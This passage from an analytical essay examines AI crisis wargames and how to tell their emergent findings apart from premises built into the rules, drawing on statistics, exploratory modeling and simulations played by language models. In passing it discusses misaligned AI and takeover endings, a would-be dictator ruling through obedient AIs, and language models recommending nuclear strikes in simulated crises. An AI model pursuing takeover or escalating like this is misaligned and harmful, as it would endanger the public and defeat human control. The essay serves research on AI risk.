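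Before anyone had a finished system, a few groups agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly, although somebody usually cheated. In the earlier version of the game, Avin and colleagues found that cooperation on safety was often necessary for all players to reach a good outcome. An agreement made before anyone has the most advanced AI leaves time to use the delay and can also bind rivals. A team that holds back a finished system on the last turn gets neither benefit. This suggests that the timing of the choice may explain part of the result.

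The apparent benefit of cooperation also calls for some caution. Under the rules, more safety research seems to improve a team's prospects, so working together on it should help almost by design. Avin and colleagues also found that players reached agreements more easily when they already leaned toward cooperation. Suppose cooperative groups avoid catastrophe 70% of the time and other groups 30%, with or without an agreement. If all the cooperative groups reach an agreement and no others do, games with an agreement will avoid catastrophe more than twice as often as games without one, even though the agreements made no difference.

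The finding still supports the limited conclusion that people who have nearly won a race, with no later chance to win and no personal stake in the damage, are very unlikely to stop when someone merely offers them the option. A government that relied on companies to delay voluntarily at that point would take a large risk. The games can't show how often real companies would refuse, because a real company can compete again later and its executives have to live with the outcome.

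### One person takes over the world

"So many" of the AI Futures Project's games reportedly end with a single ruler. The phrase comes from the episode description for The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), not from Kokotajlo, and no count supports it, so it can't establish how common these endings are.

The project's forecasts give a rough comparison. In a scenario about a chief executive who quietly seizes power, the AI Futures Project put the chance of one using AI to become a dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. The range covers different team members' guesses, and the probability is higher if small groups are included. If AI failed to take over in half of 30 games, those figures would imply that between 0.3 and three games ended with a chief executive as dictator. "So many" sounds like more than that, though it could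 include presidents and other rulers. If such endings are much more common in the games than the forecasts imply, something about the games may be producing them.

A small cast plausibly makes it easier for a player to seize power. Suppose a would-be dictator needs everyone in a chain of command to cooperate, and each person independently has an 80% chance of doing so. All of them cooperate 51% of the time in a chain of three people, but only about 1% of the time in a chain of 20. A game for a dozen players has few if any seats for the generals, judges, engineers and civil servants who might refuse. In the session that Adler describes, one person represented the whole AI safety community. Unless the facilitator adds resistance from people no one is playing, a player has only a handful of people to persuade or defeat.

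Kokotajlo defends the small cast by arguing that advanced AI would shorten the chain of command in real life. He told 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". A dictator with obedient AIs, for example, would not need to persuade 20 officials. He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything.

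If this is right, a small cast is a realistic model of the future. But the concentration of power is then a premise of the game, so endings in which one person holds all the power can't confirm it. The games can show what people do once a few of them have that much control, such as whether they share it, fight over it or trust each other to give it up.

One reader of *AI 2027*, commenting on Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, challenged the assumption that a limited number of people make the decisions about advanced AI. The commenter wanted to see a scenario in which a recession or new tariffs lead a company's funders to demand revenue, so the company has to sell its current AI and cut back on research. Wider use of the AI might then provoke enough public anger to bring in regulation. None of this can happen in a game without funders or a public, unless the facilitator introduces it.

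Another commenter objected to treating everyone outside the United States and China as a background character. Someone replied that France could scrap much of its regulation, offer AI researchers lifetime visas and set aside ten gigawatts of power, or that Singapore could treat AI as a threat to its survival. The same person thought these moves mainly showed how hard it would be for such countries to matter. That may be fair, but players who represent France have a stronger incentive than a commenter to find a better move.

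The early unstructured games of Intelligence Rising had larger casts, which included militaries, health services, advocacy groups, universities and the United Nations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that actors without advanced AI research, or the authority to govern it directly, had very few available actions and usually had little effect on the outcome. They argue that a game with few actors can still tell a plausible story because a handful of companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. They also think a full-scale game with many more actors would be prudent where possible.

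These trials are better evidence than an untested assumption, but the facilitator judged what each actor could accomplish. If an advocacy group organized a strike at an AI company, whether the strike succeeded depended on the facilitator's view of strikes. Avin and colleagues also gave a somewhat different account in 2020, writing that varying the roles had let them explore the narratives that emerge with different groups and kinds of power. They listed the focus on powerful actors as a limitation. The current game expands mostly by adding technology companies. Axios reports that the organizers can add Google or another such company when there are extra players.

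Intelligence Rising also has a small cast, but none of its 12 clusters describes one person taking over the world. Its players act in teams, usually of two or three, so an ambitious individual has to persuade teammates. The team wins together, and play usually stops soon after someone deploys the most advanced AI, before the winners have to decide who among them controls it. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, individual players hold offices such as the presidency, and play can continue as the AI grows more powerful. A small cast may make a single ruler more likely, but it probably also matters whether designers give roles to individuals or teams, and when they end the game.

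## How can emergent findings be separated from assumptions?

Some of the recurring results in Intelligence Rising can be traced to its design just by reading the rules, but others could have come from either the rules or the players. Organizers can narrow down the cause with six tests, which require anything from an afternoon of writing to a second research project.

| Test | Rough cost | What it can detect | Where it fails |
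|---|---|---|---|
| List every premise and its source | An afternoon | Results that restate an assumption | Premises the designers haven't noticed |
| Predict the result from the briefing | A few hours per person | Results that nobody needed a game to reach | Predictors may be right because they understand people |
| Replace the players with random or default moves | Days, if a computer can apply the rules | Endings that the rules produce alone | Random moves rarely add up to a plan |
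| Change one premise and replay | As many games again | Results that depend on that premise | The other premises stay fixed |
| Vary several premises together | Dozens to thousands of games | Premises that matter only in combination | There are too many combinations to play |
| Have another team build its own game | A separate project | Assumptions peculiar to the first team | Beliefs that both teams share |

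### Writing the premises down

The list should give the source of each premise, which might be a measurement, a published forecast or the need to finish the game on time. Writing down the premises and their sources before the first game keeps designers from later mistaking an assumption for a finding.

Many rules will have little evidence behind them. *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces* (Frank and Bartels, 2022), a RAND volume with a chapter on games, explains that designers who lack a tested model of social behavior often base their rules on theory or official doctrine. That may be fine for teaching, but in research it risks "baking in behavioral assumptions" that keep the game from producing anything new. For example, casualties can make a population rally behind a war or turn against it. The public's reaction to a deadly AI incident is just as hard to predict, so a designer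 who makes every incident lower the government's support by two points has assumed that reaction in advance.

Some premises are hard to see until somebody tries to act on them. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a proposal as a story while asking what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. The project's writers applied this to their own plan, in which the United States and China agree to a pause before either has a superhuman coder. They realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of this technology didn't exist, so they added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story. A game designer who wrote only "the treaty holds if both sides comply" would have assumed the technology without noticing.

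Facilitators will add premises during play, so they should record each ruling and its odds. But a list of premises doesn't show which ones matter. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenarios have the same weakness, since readers can't tell which details are "load-bearing" and may argue about minor ones.

### Predicting the result before play

Designers can ask several outsiders to read the briefing and rules and write down what they expect to happen, while the designers make their own predictions separately. A result that everyone predicted adds little.

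In a hypothetical game about companies racing to build superintelligence, the designers set an 80% chance that the AI is misaligned. They expect about 75% of games to end in catastrophe, and outsiders who have read the briefing expect about 65%. The organizers then run ten games, and seven end in catastrophe. Readers of a report that most games ended badly would learn almost nothing that the outsiders hadn't already inferred.

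Other results of the same ten games could be more informative. Perhaps the outsiders gave only a 10% chance that the company with the best safety record would usually be the first to sabotage a rival, and it was. Information theory offers a measure of how surprising this is:

surprise in bits = log₂(1 / probability given beforehand)

A result that the outsiders considered 90% likely carries about 0.15 bits of information, while one they considered 10% likely carries about 3.3 bits, more than 20 times as much.

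*Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017, War on the Rocks) describes a RAND project that modeled how countries might escalate or calm a conflict in space. Before paying for a program that could examine thousands of cases, the team had people play a short version by hand. Players took some actions to signal their intentions to the other side, a motive the designers had left out of the model. The model was in effect a written prediction of what players might do, and play showed where it was incomplete.

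Comparing outcomes with outsiders' predictions can mislead in both directions. Outsiders may predict a betrayal because they understand people, and in that case the games do confirm something about people. A surprise can come from an obscure rule or an unlucky die roll instead of the players. Outsiders also have to write down their predictions before play begins, because people who know how something ended tend to believe they expected it.

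### Taking the players out

If random moves lead to catastrophe about as often as human players' moves do, the rules could be causing most of the catastrophes. In the invented game, a computer plays 10,000 times with random moves, and 65% of the runs end in catastrophe, compared with 70% when people play.

Economists have used the same idea. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs make random bids and offers in a simulated market, barring them only from trading at a loss. The market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders. Much of that efficiency therefore came from the market's rules and didn't require intelligent traders.

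The players' choices may still have been important despite the five-point gap, because teams moving at random rarely try the most promising strategies. For example, if a treaty needs five consecutive rounds of diplomacy and each team picks from ten moves a round, such a team has a one in 100,000 chance of completing its part in the first five rounds.

Organizers should therefore also try fixed strategies, such as having every company race or every team cooperate from the start. If catastrophe follows in 85% of runs when everyone races and 25% when everyone cooperates, choices matter a great deal under these rules. The result with people is then more interesting, because they could have lowered the rate to 25% but did no better than random moves. If every strategy the organizers try gives a rate between 60% and 70%, the players probably never had much influence over the ending.

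This test takes little effort only when a computer can apply the rules. For a game that relies on a facilitator's judgment, organizers could draw moves at random from past games and have the facilitator rule on them without telling the facilitator where they came from. If the games still end the same way, the facilitator is probably determining the ending.

### Changing one premise

Bartels's 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, uses the term "alternative conditions" for games that compare people's decisions in different circumstances. Designers change one feature of the situation, keep everything else the same and see whether players act differently. The US-led pause game and "Optimal China" were an informal comparison of this kind, though they differed in more than one premise.

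The AI Futures Project's "what if" questions are a good source of premises to change. A second version of a game could assume that alignment is much harder than expected, that the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or that timelines are long enough for China to build its own chip supply.

In the invented game, the designers cut the chance of misalignment from 80% to 40%. In the next ten games, the catastrophe rate is 30%, down from 70%. That drop is eight times as large as the gap between human play and random moves, so the catastrophe rate appears to depend heavily on a number the designers chose.

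The size of the drop also raises a question about the players. Let m be the chance of misalignment, a the share of misaligned games that end in catastrophe and b the share of aligned games that do:

catastrophe rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b

If players behave the same way at both settings, a and b stay the same. Halving m then cuts the catastrophe rate by at most half, and by exactly half only if an aligned AI never leads to catastrophe, so the rate shouldn't fall below 35%. A true rate of 30% would mean that behavior had changed as well, for instance because players who were less afraid of the AI put more effort into avoiding war.

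Ten games are far too few to establish this. Even the main comparison is shaky:

| | Catastrophes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original premises | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| People, chance of misalignment halved | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Random moves, original premises | 6,500 of 10,000 | 65% | 64% to 66% |

If the change of premise had no effect, randomly splitting the 20 human endings into two sets of ten would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. As with the teams in the Taiwan Strait experiment, around 24 games at each setting would usually be enough to detect a true difference of this size. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 70% with people from 65% with random moves would take about 700 played games, and the published analysis of Intelligence Rising covered 43.

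The designers could fairly report that outsiders foresaw the catastrophe rate, that random moves came close to reproducing it, and that it probably depends strongly on the assumed chance of misalignment. These results wouldn't support the claim that AI races usually end in catastrophe. Anyone would have predicted that safer AI leads to fewer catastrophes, but the size of the effect might be a new finding.

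### Premises that matter only together

A premise can seem unimportant because of how the designers set another one. In a second invented game, two governments try to keep a treaty to slow AI development. The table shows how often the treaty holds.

| | Inspectors rarely notice cheating | Inspectors usually notice cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months until superintelligence | 5% | 10% |
| 36 months until superintelligence | 10% | 60% |

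Designers who start at the top left and change one premise at a time will see a gain of five percentage points from each change and conclude that neither premise matters much. Changing both together produces a gain of 55 points, because good inspections take time to set up and extra time helps little if nobody notices cheating.

Testing every combination of premises soon becomes impractical. Eight premises with just two settings each give 256 combinations, or 2,560 games if each combination is played ten times. Statisticians can choose 16 combinations that show each premise's average effect without confusing it with the joint effect of any pair, but these won't always show which pairs have a joint effect. If each combination is played only once, each estimate also comes from comparing just eight games with eight others.

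RAND researchers have long faced this problem with computer models. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes distinguished models that predict how a system will behave from computational experiments that help people reason under great uncertainty. In these experiments, researchers run many versions of a model, built on different assumptions, to learn under which assumptions a conclusion holds.

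According to *Validation of exploratory modeling*, researchers who explore many versions of a model have to defend their research strategy, including which set of models they considered, how they sampled from it and how they got from the runs to their conclusions. They can't validate the work by showing that one version is correct. Organizers of a series of AI crisis games have to defend their strategy too. A hundred games in which one company leads can't support a claim about close races, however carefully the organizers ran them.

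*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* combines this approach with robust decision methods, which look for policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures. People don't have to agree first on how likely each future is. Suppose policy A prevents catastrophe in 90% of games with a fast takeoff and 40% of games with a slow one, while policy B prevents it in 70% of both. Policy A is better only for someone who thinks a fast takeoff is more than 60% likely. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 50% can therefore both support policy B.

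Written scenarios are a cheaper way to vary several premises. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion, to clarify how assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different problems for policymakers. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six named uncertainties in different ways to produce five scenarios.

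Six uncertainties with only two settings each allow 64 combinations, so readers can't tell from five stories which uncertainty caused a difference between them. The stories are better suited to checking whether a plan fails in one of several very different worlds. GO-Science deliberately leaves out UK government policy interventions so that officials can add a policy themselves and consider what it would change.

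### Giving the question to another team

Designers can vary only the premises they think of. If a second team designs a game from the same question, such as "Could two governments agree to slow AI before either has superintelligence?", but doesn't see the first team's rules, it will make different choices without trying to. It might give legislatures a role or let companies go bankrupt.

Experts who work separately on the same question can differ more than they expect. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Game designers have even more room to differ, because they don't share a data set.

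The more independent two teams' premises are, the more their agreement counts as evidence that a pattern is real. Suppose a pattern appears in 90% of well-built games if it is real, and in 50% if it is only a product of design choices. If the pattern starts with a 50% chance of being real, observing it in one game raises that chance to 64%, and observing it in a second, independently designed game raises it to 76%. If the second team copied the first team's premises, any design flaw would carry over, and the chance would stay near 64%.

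Separate teams built Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, so these two games come closest to being independent tests. But both are built on the premise of rapid AI progress and draw heavily on players who already work on AI, so their shared finding that races are dangerous is weaker evidence than it seems. When two games produce different findings, the teams still have to find out why. The simplest way is to swap one premise at a time between the games.

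### Letting language models play

Automated players could make it practical to test hundreds of changes to a game's premises. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) introduced Snow Globe, which uses language models to play games in which players describe their moves in ordinary language. They pointed out that organizers could use it to play a game many times and see the range of possible outcomes. IQT Labs' Snow Globe code, which became read-only in March 2026, includes an example exercise about responding to an AI incident.

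With a system like this, the designers of the race game could try dozens of combinations of timeline, inspections and misalignment overnight, but the results would depend on the model's assumptions instead of the players'. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) found in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that giving simulated players different personalities could significantly change the course of a game. Yet Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned toward diplomacy even when this contradicted its assigned personality. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. If a game run with Mistral produced many treaties, the choice of model might therefore explain them more than anything in the briefing.

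The largest measurement of these effects covers single decisions about nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios. They varied the country the model was advising and, in crisis scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

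| What changed between crisis prompts | How often models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with five identical runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of prompts |
| The model | From 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) |
| The country receiving advice | From 10% (United States) to 31% (North Korea) |
| Added sentences about a threat to survival and a nuclear strike | Between 1.3 percentage points lower and 8.3 higher, depending on the model |

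Switching models could therefore matter more than adding the sentences. An organizer who changed a premise and upgraded to a newer model at the same time wouldn't know which change had altered the result. The differences between countries may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, which the models sometimes cited, rather than errors. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

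Variation between identical runs accumulates over a whole game. If each of ten decisions had an independent 24% chance of being one where identical runs could differ on nuclear weapons, 94% of games would contain at least one such decision. A single automated playthrough is therefore very weak evidence.

A fixed set of answers can also hide a result. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option. In arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation every time. A simulation of AI treaty talks that allowed only "cooperate" or "refuse" could miss the kind of deal players would choose most often.

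Starting conditions also need a control. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models playing eight countries started from an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation, and initially escalated in all three. A researcher who had tested only the invasion could easily have attributed the escalation to it.

Kenneth Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises, which others took as a sign of how the models themselves are disposed to act. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that some of this aggression comes from the games. They had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, the states avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed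 Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

The evidence for League and Dawson's explanation is still thin. They ran each version only a few times, and unlike in Payne's setup, their players had no assigned goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. If Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the aggressive goal may lead to nuclear use only when combined with those weapons. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying both the goals and the form of the moves, which would be an inexpensive way to change several premises together.

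Even the language of the prompt can be an unlisted premise. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model reads a fixed history of nine escalating rounds and chooses only the tenth move, for a country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned about the same crisis in Japanese than in English.

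More runs won't remove such a bias. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every weighing wrong by the same amount. For an estimated rate:

typical error² = bias² + rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs

If an outcome occurs in about 50% of runs and the model's bias is 15 percentage points, the typical error in the estimated rate falls from about 22 points after ten runs to 15 after a thousand. More runs won't reduce it below 15. Comparing models from different companies can reveal that at least one is biased. If they all agree, they may still share a bias, because they learned from much of the same text.

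Players that have read the same material may all repeat events from it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the simulated world. This is a particular problem for AI crisis games because recent models have probably read *AI 2027* and much of the discussion about it. A model playing China might steal an American company's weights because that happens in the story, and the organizers could mistake the theft for a strategy that emerged from the game. They could check by changing the names and dates, or by running a version in which China would gain nothing from the theft.

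Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks (2026) that games between language models can teach researchers about the models but offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that humans control. AI crisis games are a partial exception, because one of the roles is an AI, and a language model may play it more realistically than a person can. For human roles such as presidents and executives, automated play is more useful for screening which assumptions to test with human players. If halving the chance of misalignment affects outcomes with five models, while changing the number of companies affects them with none, organizers have a reason to test misalignment first in their limited human games. They should still vary the number of companies in a few human games, since the models could all be missing the same effect.

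### A form for reporting results

Few organizers will carry out all six tests, but any of them could publish four short entries with each result: the premises, the result, the range of premises tested and the change that would overturn the result. Organizers will often have tested few alternative premises, and the third entry would show readers that.

In a note to its post on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project writes that its exercise is useful partly because it produces scenarios "roughly in equilibrium", since each participant follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role. This claim is a good test case for separating emergent findings from assumptions.

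| Entry | The exercise produces scenarios roughly in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Premises | About a dozen players who pursue their roles' goals, rounds of about half an hour, rapid AI progress, and a facilitator who rules on moves |
| Result | Few actors finish with an obviously better move that they failed to make; the post offers an argument for this but no measurement |
| Range tested | More than 30 runs, with varied players and AI values but fast AI progress throughout |
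| What would overturn it | Reviewers with more time often find moves that would have changed the ending |

The second entry shows a gap in the argument, because a player can follow a role's incentives faithfully and still miss the best move, particularly with half an hour to think. If each of 12 players found their best move 90% of the time, all 12 would do so in only 28% of rounds. "Roughly" allows for some mistakes, but one missed move can matter a great deal, as Agent-4's passivity showed.

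The fourth entry describes a test that the project could run on games it has already played. It could give the records of ten games to new reviewers, with each reviewer taking one role and having a day to look for a better move. A facilitator who hadn't seen the original endings would then rule on what followed. The project would have to decide beforehand how many changed endings would count against the claim. It might accept one or two in ten, but six would mean that the games regularly stop well short of equilibrium. The facilitator should also rule on some of the original moves, mixed in with the new ones, because a different facilitator might reach a different ending even from the same moves.

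A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that some leaders act on ego or whim and don't reliably pursue their country's interests. If so, a game could pass this test and still be a poor guide to what governments would do. The project's answer is that a scenario may depart from equilibrium as long as the writer states the reason. In a game, that reason belongs in the first entry, as a premise about how the leader behaves. Until someone runs the test, the exercises support only the weaker claim that a dozen people pursuing separate goals will catch some moves that a single writer would overlook.
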